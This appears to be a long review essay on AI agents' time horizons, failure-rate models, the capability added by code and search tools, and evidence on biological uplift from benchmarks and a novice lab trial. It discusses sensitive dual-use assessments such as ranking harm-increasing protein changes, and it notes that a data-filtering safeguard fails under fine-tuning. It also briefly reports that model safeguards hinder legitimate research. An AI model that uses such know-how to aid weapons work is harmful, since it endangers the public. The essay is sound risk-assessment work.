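The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In METR's revised figures, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. Over a year, a 196-day doubling time would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, and an 89-day doubling time by about 17. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would multiply the horizon by eight in a year. Progress has probably sped up, but the shortest estimate is based on the fewest models and is the most sensitive to the starting date.

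Horizons are much shorter when a higher success rate is required. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both doubled at almost the same pace. The gap can be wider for individual models. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%, so someone who needed the agent to succeed four times out of five could give it only about an hour's work.

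### Where the measurement runs out

The fitted curve can locate the 50% point only if the agent fails enough of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks. By February 2026 the expanded suite was nearly saturated too, according to a METR progress report (2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The figure for that model is only a lower bound, so we can't tell from it whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

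The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 required much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Several models that appeared to leap ahead within this range had made only modest gains. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend as a whole, and outside that range, human time was a good predictor of difficulty.

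METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reported, citing MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. In the retry formula, work of this kind probably has a low $d$.

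The gap may be even larger outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, based on data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart's trend would predict. Some gap is expected, because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score. But company data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give an agent. If they choose harder work as agents improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability.

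### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, so its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. This is the horizon formula with minutes in place of steps. It explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work: with even odds on Monday's work and on Tuesday's, it finishes both only a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes against 59, or about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

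Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of constant risk by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

The risk of failure stays constant during a task if $\kappa$ is 1, falls if it is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. METR's horizons also suggest a value below 1, since an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 0.6 to 0.8.

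This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of constant risk. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than he had predicted. He also pointed out that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well but give different estimates at high reliability. The 99% horizon is twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's. For a task where one failure would expose or stop the person attempting it, the two estimates are too far apart to show whether an agent could do the job.

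This curve could come from a risk of failure that falls during each task, which would suggest that agents recover from errors or get easier work once they are under way. It could also come from a mix of easier and harder tasks in which the risk never falls. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a 10% risk. Average success is then about 63% on ten-minute tasks and 27% on one-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would infer a risk of nearly 5% a minute over the first ten minutes and under 2% a minute after that, because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

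Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no horizon curve of METR's form or of the Weibull form can rule out a risk of failure that rises within each task, however precise the data. Repeated attempts at the same task can test for a rising risk. If the risk is constant, an agent's chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task equals its chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. If the two one-hour successes are more likely than the single two-hour success, the risk rises within tasks.

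Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk in any model. The results pointed to a rising risk for the five leading models in the older data, but in the newer data that finding disappeared for tasks with actual human timings. The test also depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, for example that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the risk does rise, the reason could be that errors compound during a task, as self-conditioning would predict, or that the difficulty of tasks for an agent grows faster than the time they take people. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

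### From a steady trend to a sudden success

Because the risk of failure compounds over the length of a task, steady growth in an agent's time horizon can look like a jump in its success rate on tasks of a given length. On the half-life model, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes about 6% of eight-hour tasks. After three doublings of the horizon, which take a year if it doubles every four months, the agent completes 71%. Over that year, its risk of failure per minute falls from 0.58% to 0.07%, a change that would barely show up in a test made of one-minute tasks.

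METR's curves are shallower. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the same three doublings raise the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 23% to 64%. But these rates are averages over tasks of unequal difficulty. Repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result, so many tasks are ones an agent almost always fails or almost always completes. A particular task may go from the first kind to the second between two versions of a model, and the trend in horizons is little help in predicting when this will happen for a particular dangerous task.

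Compounding also doesn't explain why the individual steps became more reliable, or why the horizon seems to have grown faster after 2024. And it applies only when the model can do every step at least some of the time. If one step in a hundred requires knowledge the model lacks, it will fail the task however reliable it is on the other 99 and however often it retries. Once training, a tool or a person supplies that knowledge, the model may immediately be able to complete the whole task, because it could already do the other steps.

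## What running code adds to an unchanged model

A code interpreter supplies one kind of missing step, exact computation, without changing the model's weights. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that this makes new solutions possible, rather than only making old ones quicker to find. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's correct attempts, which makes similar attempts more likely. Wu and colleagues had argued that such training can't teach a text-only model a solution to which the original model gave a probability of zero, because the model never produces that solution and so training can't reward it. They called this limit the "invisible leash", and Lin and Xu argue that tools remove it.

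### An answer the model can't guess

The support of a model, for a given prompt, is the set of all texts it could produce. For real models this is too generous, because they give almost every text some minute probability, including a correct answer to almost any question. Lin and Xu therefore use the empirical support, which leaves out any text less likely than a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(p)=\{y : p(y\mid x)\ge\varepsilon\}.$$

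Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the whole record of an attempt, including any tool calls and their results, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the chance that the model produces that record. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a solution that turns up once in a billion attempts doesn't count.

The theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, a model's empirical support with a tool includes everything in its support without the tool, plus additional solutions. The first part holds because the model can always ignore the tool and still produce any solution that uses text alone.

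For the second half, Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new question with a random string of $m$ zeros and ones and repeats the same string whenever the question comes up again. Suppose a problem requires the oracle's string. A model that can call the oracle gets the string for certain. A model that can't must guess, and guesses right with probability $2^{-m}$. If the rest of the solution $y^*$ is equally likely either way, then

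$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*\mid x)=p_{\text{tool}}(y^*\mid x)\cdot 2^{-m}.$$

Suppose the model with the tool succeeds half the time. With a string of 10 bits, the text-only model succeeds about once in 2,000 attempts, so it has roughly a 12% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. With 40 bits, it succeeds about once in two trillion attempts. For any threshold between the two models' probabilities, the solution is inside the empirical support of the model with the tool and outside that of the text-only model.

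The first half of the proof shows that a model with a tool can still produce each text-only solution with some probability. The theorem requires that probability to stay above $\varepsilon$, and the proof doesn't show this. A real model might do worse on a problem because its prompt offers a tool it doesn't need.

Lin and Xu present the random oracle as an idealised version of real functions such as SHA-256, which turns any data into a string of 256 bits. Unlike a random oracle, SHA-256 has public rules, which a model could in principle work through in text, one operation at a time. Lin and Xu therefore needed a second argument to show that a tool still matters for such functions.

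### Ten million checks

Code can take far fewer tokens than the same work written out in prose. Suppose a problem requires checking every whole number up to ten million. A program can do this with a loop that takes a few dozen tokens to write, and checking a billion numbers wouldn't require a longer loop. A model working in prose has to write out each check, which would take a hundred million tokens at ten tokens per check. In Lin and Xu's own experiments, responses were limited to 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 checks.

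A strategy is the set of all texts that carry out the same algorithm. It is feasible under a budget of $B$ tokens if the model could produce at least one of those texts within the budget, counting the prompt and everything that goes into and comes out of the tool. For any budget, a large enough problem makes carrying out the algorithm in prose too long, while a program that does the same work still fits. The interpreter therefore makes more strategies feasible.

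The theorem does not account for running time. A computer can do ten million simple checks in seconds, but a loop over $2^{100}$ possibilities, which is just as short to write, would take far too long to finish. The model also needs a short way to give the program its data. Another example from the paper is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which one call to a standard library can solve. The system has a million coefficients, so the call is short only if they are already in a file or can be computed from a formula.

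Both theorems prove that certain problems exist. Because they compare idealised systems, they don't show how common such problems are or whether a particular model would write the right program. They also have no bearing on danger by themselves, since the oracle's string is useless to anyone and a long loop may only count prime numbers. To conclude from these proofs that running code gives a model a dangerous capability, one would have to show that the model had been unable to do harm because it lacked exact computation.

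Lin and Xu informally extend the reasoning to other tools. A passage from a search engine resembles the oracle's string, because the more surprising its content, the less likely the model was to write it unaided. An external file can hold more than the context window, so a model can use it to run algorithms that need more memory than its prompt provides.

### An experiment with and without Python

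To see whether real models gain in this way, Lin and Xu trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 maths problems. One could run Python during training, while the other worked only in text. They then tested both on the 512 hardest problems that a program could reliably check from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions.

| Attempts at each problem | Solved with Python | Solved in text only |
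|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 51.5% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 62.7% |
| 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

One attempt with Python did about as well as eight without it, and eight attempts with Python did about as well as 256 without. Extra attempts could therefore make up for the missing tool, but the number needed rose steeply. After 256 attempts at each problem, 15.4% of the problems (about 79) had been solved only with Python, and 1.8% (about 9) only without it.

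To test whether Python was acting only as a calculator, Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade each problem from 1 to 5 by how far a standard algorithm would solve it. The model with Python had its largest advantage on the most algorithmic problems, but it still solved about 9 percentage points more of the least algorithmic ones after 256 attempts.

These comparisons may combine the effect of Python with the effect of extra training on maths. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version, but in the repeated-attempts test they label the tool model "RL trained" and the other model simply "Qwen3 8B", which could be the original model without the extra training. If so, the bias is probably smaller at 256 attempts than at one. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in text mostly raises the success rate of a single attempt, and that the original model often overtakes the trained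 one when both get many attempts.

Lin and Xu also read the model's solutions and found that it used code in three ways. Sometimes it reasoned the problem into a form that a program could solve. One question asked how many pairs of whole numbers up to 100 allow a certain polygon to fit in a circle. The model derived an equation in prose, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and found 940 that worked. The model also used code to explore. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, it took a candidate answer of $\sqrt3$ from a simple case, computed the roots in several other cases, and then turned to an algebraic proof. Finally, it used code as a calculator to do tedious arithmetic when it already had a plan.

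Using the tool more did not by itself improve the model's answers. When Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage early use of code, the model went from 1.3 rounds of code per problem to 3.3, but its accuracy on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, stayed about the same.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into training compute. If training a model took compute $C$, and a model without the enhancement would need training compute $C'$ to match the enhanced model's score, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

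Toolformer, a model from 2023, shows how this works. Its developers took an existing model with 6.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Training the original model had taken about $1.5\times10^{22}$ operations. With its tools, Toolformer outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations to train. A model without tools would have needed more than that to match Toolformer, so

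$$\frac{C'}{C}>\frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{1.5\times10^{22}}\approx 21.$$

The fine-tuning took about $10^{19}$ operations, which Davidson and colleagues estimate was roughly 0.1% of the original training compute. The gain depended heavily on the task. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times as much compute. On translation it hardly improved, even though it could call a translator. Its compute-equivalent gain on that task was about 1, and a gain of 1 means no improvement.

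Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Toolformer and GPT-3 came from different families of models, so something other than the tools may explain part of the difference. Developers also tend to report the benchmarks that make their methods look best. On a benchmark where extra compute barely helps, even a modest improvement produces an enormous estimate. The measure is meaningless when a model without tools can't do the task at all. Lin and Xu's oracle is the extreme case, since no amount of training would help a model guess the string.

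The gain may also depend on the size of the model. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026), a study with hypotheses and tests fixed in advance, tested how well agents could find the relevant part of a software project, either with a plain text search or with extra tools that reported the structure of the code. The extra tools raised accuracy from 11.4% to 21.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 28.9% to 31.4% for one with 32 billion. The smaller model with the tools still did worse than the larger one without them. When the researchers kept the tools but removed the useful information from their output, the gain disappeared.

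### Scores with and without tools in 2026

Toolformer's result is three years old and compared two different models, but more recent tests have scored the same model with and without tools. In *The Endless Exam*, Zhang (2026) asked models to construct mathematical objects, such as the largest possible network in which each point has at most four neighbours and any two points are at most five steps apart. A score of 100 means that a model's constructions were, on average, as good as the reference ones, and scores have no upper limit.

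| Model | Without tools | With code and web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.9 | 143.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 180.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9 | 119.4 |

Tools changed how the models ranked. Opus 5.5 was well behind Astra without tools and well ahead with them, and Luna with tools beat Astra without them. No one could have predicted how much each model would gain from the scores without tools alone.

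The scores don't show how much of the gain came from running code. Models with tools could also search the web, and they had two hours and no token limit, while those without tools could write at most 128,000 tokens per problem. On the 30 problems where the reference was the best published construction, all three models came within 4% of it on average with tools but never beat it, possibly because they looked the constructions up. Searching could also have helped on the other 39 problems, where the gains were largest, because those references came from Zhang's own algorithms and may be weaker than published work.

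*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), by Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, came closer to isolating the effect of code. Its 100 questions came from 49 research mathematicians, under guidelines that ruled out questions that were hard only because of the computation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web in both runs, solved 68 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one. The run with the interpreter also used a higher effort setting, so the interpreter may not account for the whole gain. Without the interpreter, the model often used up its tokens on repeated searches and left 16 questions unanswered. Answering all 16 correctly would have raised its score only to 84.

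In the spring of 2026, running code made models do worse. Stump and colleagues switched code execution off for their main test because the models attempted brute-force computations that timed out or ended in errors. Models released from July onwards balanced code, search and reasoning much better.

Tools can also narrow the gap between models. On *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial certification exams, access to a terminal and the web raised every model's score. The best proprietary model's lead over the best open one fell from 12.4 points to 4.4, with scores of 97.3 and 92.9 with tools. The lead shrank partly because scores can't go above 100. The open model still made more than twice as many errors, and models that scored higher without tools generally scored higher with them too.

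An average gain can hide losses on individual questions. On *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of visual search in crowded scenes, one weaker model got 26 more questions right with tools but got 17 wrong that it had answered correctly without them. A high score with tools can also mislead because the model may be able to answer some of the questions without them. *REDSearcher* (2026) tested several rival search agents with their tools switched off and found that they could still answer a fair number of questions, perhaps because their training had covered the same material.

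### Learning to use the interpreter

Simply offering Python to a model can lower its score. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it to Qwen3 models on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The 30-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before answering fell from 66% to 58%, although it made almost no tool calls. A version without long reasoning used Python more often and fell further, from 51.3% to 39.5%. Both models could have ignored the tool and solved the problems as before, but the first half of Lin and Xu's proof doesn't rule out that they would do worse.

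Cheng and colleagues then taught two of the models to use Python. They collected solutions from a larger model that wrote short pieces of code, each building on the results of the last, because small models learned this style more easily than long, self-contained programs. They chose problems on which the larger model did much better with Python than without, and fine-tuned the small models on its solutions. Finally, they trained the small models with reinforcement learning on very hard problems, rewarding only correct answers, not tool use.

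They also had to mix in solutions written entirely in text. Without these, the smaller model's text-only score fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model had learned to write programs, and when it had no interpreter, it still wrote them, made up the output and continued from there.

| Model, on BeyondAIME | Before training, text only | After training, text only | After training, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
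| 4 billion parameters | 54.3% | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| 30 billion parameters | 65.9% | 71.0% | 82.5% |

The middle column provides the comparison missing from Lin and Xu's experiment. Training alone added 4 to 5 points, and access to Python added about 12 more, so most of the gain for these models depended on the tool. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 71.8% using only text. After training, the 30-billion-parameter model scored almost as high without Python and more than ten points higher with it.

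These gains did not require longer answers. Cheng and colleagues' models wrote shorter responses with Python than in text alone. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) repairs faulty attempts at tool use and trains models on them. Its correct solutions were also shorter than those of most rival methods. Both results fit the argument from token budgets, since a few lines of code can replace pages of working.

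This complicates the claim that tools turn one ability into others without retraining, which was false for the Qwen3 models until Cheng and colleagues trained them. But once a model has learnt to use an interpreter, anyone who connects one gets the benefit at once. The training can also look like a failure halfway through. The 30-billion-parameter model first called Python much more often while its accuracy fell, and its accuracy recovered and rose only later. Testers who fine-tuned a model only briefly could wrongly conclude that code didn't help it.

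Although Cheng and colleagues trained the models only on mathematics, the models also improved in other subjects. The 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.9% to 53.0% on FrontierScience, a test that involves scientific computation, and from 61.5% to 73.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The lower scores are from the original model working in text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of Python from that of the extra training.

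## Search and specialised software: the evidence from biology

An agent can use a search engine or a database to look up facts that it can't compute with a code interpreter. It can also get predictions about proteins and DNA from specialised programs, whose developers have analysed far more biological data than would fit in a prompt.

### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

To measure what a search tool adds, researchers need a model that lacks the knowledge in question. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing documents on hazardous areas of biology from the training data. They preferred to filter too much rather than too little. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training text. They also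 trained an unfiltered model of the same design for comparison.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models for the missing knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Scores on such questions can mislead, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For a second set of 1,076 questions, they didn't list the options together, but measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second set, and filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

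The researchers then wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well with the abstract. The same filtered models had largely resisted 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text, so supplying the knowledge in a prompt was easier than training it back in. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped models from using the abstract, but it failed once the researchers also fine-tuned them.

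This experiment didn't test search. The model received the right abstract every time, and the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The result shows that a model can use text on a subject it never studied, but not that it can find the right paper, notice that two papers conflict, or fill a gap that no paper covers.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out, in a footnote, that a person who can give a model a search engine could use the search engine directly, so the model may add little. How much it adds depends on whether the person knows what to search for and understands the results. Testing this would require comparing people who have a model and the internet with people who have only the internet.

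### Choosing and running the software

Specialists wrote much of the software in biology for other specialists. It often has no simple interface, and its users have to prepare data, choose settings and fix errors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that coding agents were making these programs more accessible than dedicated scientific agents had in mid-2025. Drawing on interviews, it also reports that the models' safeguards often hinder legitimate research.

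Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models for RAND, an American research organisation. They first asked 61 questions about which program to use. In 32 they described only a function, such as predicting a protein's structure, and in the other 29 a goal that carried some risk. The agents could search the web and answered each question twice, once by choosing from a list of 53 programs and once by naming a program themselves.

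Six of the seven models got more than 80% of the function questions right when they had the list. All seven did worse on the questions about goals. This was partly because several models refused many of them, but accuracy also fell for models that answered nearly everything. Matching a program to a purpose may be harder than knowing what the program does, but the two sets had different questions, so the goal questions may simply have been more difficult.

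Lee and colleagues then had agents operate two programs. The first predicts how changes to a viral protein affect recognition by the immune system. The agents had to reproduce results from the program's published paper using the original code, after the researchers removed the tables containing the answers. An attempt succeeded only if the final figure was within 0.01 of the correct one. Many of the agents that tried this had high success rates, and failures often came from a single mistake in a calculation or in handling the data. The second program generates new proteins. The researchers checked whether the agents had run it properly, but not whether the proteins would work.

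Giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably help, which suggests that they failed more because of trouble running code than because they lacked biological knowledge. Lee and colleagues think a person who asked follow-up questions could have caught many of the errors, but they did not test this. They also cite an earlier OpenAI test involving a program that predicts protein structures, in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time and o1 never did. The tasks are different, but agents have clearly improved at this kind of work.

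The RAND assessment had no human comparison group and involved no laboratory work. It also provides little evidence about Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which its researchers expected to be among the most capable models, because these models refused most requests to run the immune-system program.

### Agents compared with biologists

For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited people to compare with language models. They looked for biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of hands-on molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. One task was to design pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. Another was to write a program that made a laboratory robot join the pieces. The experts had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Eight models attempted each task ten times as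 agents, with a code interpreter and, for the robot task, web search and the manufacturer's simulator.

| Average score (1 is perfect) | Designing the DNA pieces | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

All eight models beat the median expert on both tasks. But only twelve experts completed the first task and nine the second, and the format probably lowered their scores. Biologists would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated program or by hand. Here they had to write code, and several lost marks through programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can do well on these tasks largely by writing code, if it can find and interpret the biology. They did not run the same models without tools, so the scores don't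 show how much the tools contributed.

They also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. An assistant set up the robot, sent the model photographs of it, told it where each liquid was and gave it the instructions that came with a commercial kit. When a program failed to compile, the assistant passed the error message back, and the model consistently fixed the problem on the first try. All three attempts produced the intended DNA.

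The model did better here than in the simulator. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model did not always check its own work in the simulator, whereas here the assistant kept trying each program until the error messages stopped. In the retry formula given earlier, the assistant raised $d$, the chance of noticing a failure. The experiment shows that model-written code can direct physical work, at least for a standard procedure with a kit, a robot and a person to prepare everything.

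### How much the software adds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has suggested that AI agents and biological software may create greater risks together than either does alone. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested this by scoring 15 models before and after they could use such software. Each of the 30 scenarios asked for single changes to a protein that would make it more harmful in some respect. The researchers looked up the proposed changes in public databases of past experiments, which together held 187,695 measured changes, and made nothing in a laboratory. They kept the database results hidden from the models.

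Their score places each proposal among all the changes measured in the same experiment:

$$z=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $R$ is the measured effect of the proposed change, oriented so that a larger value means more risk, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the measured effects. A score of 0 is average for that experiment. Wang and colleagues averaged each model's three best proposals, giving more weight to those the model had stated more confidence in. For the roughly 16% of proposals made with tools that had no measurement, they used a computed estimate and gave it less weight.

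| | Random choice | Model alone | Model with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.359 | 0.475 |
| Share in the riskiest tenth of measured changes | 10% | 21.4% | 23.5% |

The software raised the average score by about a third. If the measured effects followed a bell curve, this would move a typical proposal from about the 64th percentile to the 68th. The share of proposals in the riskiest tenth hardly changed, so the software may have been more useful for rejecting poor proposals than for finding the best ones. Most of the advantage over random choice came from the models themselves. The models may have seen some of the public data in training, though Wang and colleagues argue that they were not simply recalling it.

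Some of the small gain may have come from revision alone rather than the software, since the models had up to four rounds to revise their proposals. Wang and colleagues ran a version with the same number of rounds and no software, but its results were too noisy to separate the two effects. They also set the models to low reasoning effort to save money, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

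Gains varied a good deal between models. Claude Opus 5 barely improved, and two models did slightly worse. The largest gain, 0.47 for Claude Fable 5, is nearly meaningless because that model refused 87 of its 90 requests. Models that started lower tended to gain more, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the software pulls models towards a common ceiling. Chance could explain part of this pattern, since a model that scores badly at first by chance will usually appear to improve.

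A program can also work correctly and still mislead the model using it. In one scenario, a program that measures how much a protein varies across related species gave results that had a strong negative correlation (−0.82) with the measured outcome, because it measured a different property from the one the task was about. Most models improved anyway, but two made their proposals noticeably worse. An agent with specialised software still needs to judge which evidence is relevant to its goal.

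DRYLAB-Bench covers only one change at a time, so it doesn't measure how several changes would interact. Wang and colleagues make no claim about how any altered organism would behave.

### Novices in a laboratory

None of these tests shows whether a model helps an untrained person do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial mentioned in the opening section. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had spent no more than two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. O'Brien and colleagues call for this comparison in their footnote.

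The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a harmless marker. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

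| | With a model | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core sequence was not significant, but with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with a model and 19% without, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

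Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that a novice with a language model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without one, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

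Gains on separate tasks also need not multiply as the earlier formula for independent steps implies. If a language model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The estimate from the same statistical model was only 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One possible reason is that the few people who can do the hardest task can usually do the others too, so help with the easier tasks rarely changes who completes the sequence.

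The clearest sign that the models helped is partial progress on the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each step except completing the DNA task. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Participants who got further in eight weeks might have finished with more time, but the trial was too short to show this.

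### From the computer to the bench

Biology benchmarks often use an expert's vocabulary, but a novice may not know what to ask or, unlike an expert, which answers to trust. In the trial, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the correct materials about as often.

Feedback is also much slower in the lab. In the trial, participants could wait up to a day for sequencing results to show whether their DNA was right, and growing cells took several days even when nothing went wrong. So they had far fewer chances to find and correct mistakes than an agent has when it repairs a program.

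A lack of hands-on skill, the usual explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. But Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on hands-on skill, and more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Models also helped most with this task.

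Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because participants needed a model to analyse sequences and recommend the right pieces and materials, and the models often got these wrong. Specialised software could plausibly correct these errors, since the agents in ABC-Bench scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on designing DNA pieces. It is unknown whether novices with such an agent would finish the task more often, because they would still have to carry out the physical steps. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for models with better scaffolds and tools, or for systems that also automate the laboratory work.

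The participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. They had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. Still, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, participants with models came to find them less helpful, and those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

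In other ways, the work was easier in the trial than it would be outside it. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to obtain equipment or join the steps into one project. A language model might also help with planning and purchasing, but this trial couldn't measure that.

### What developers concluded

Before the trial ended, the companies were treating such help as possible. O'Brien and colleagues collected several of the companies' statements from 2025. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly assist people with a basic scientific background in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which acts through tools, as highly capable in biology and chemistry.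 Google DeepMind wrote that revisions to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in the next few months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. "Cannot rule out" means that the tests were too weak, or the scores too high, to show that a model lacks the capability, not that the model was found to have it. Newer models have since replaced these, so the companies' statements are better evidence of how companies decide than of what current systems can do.

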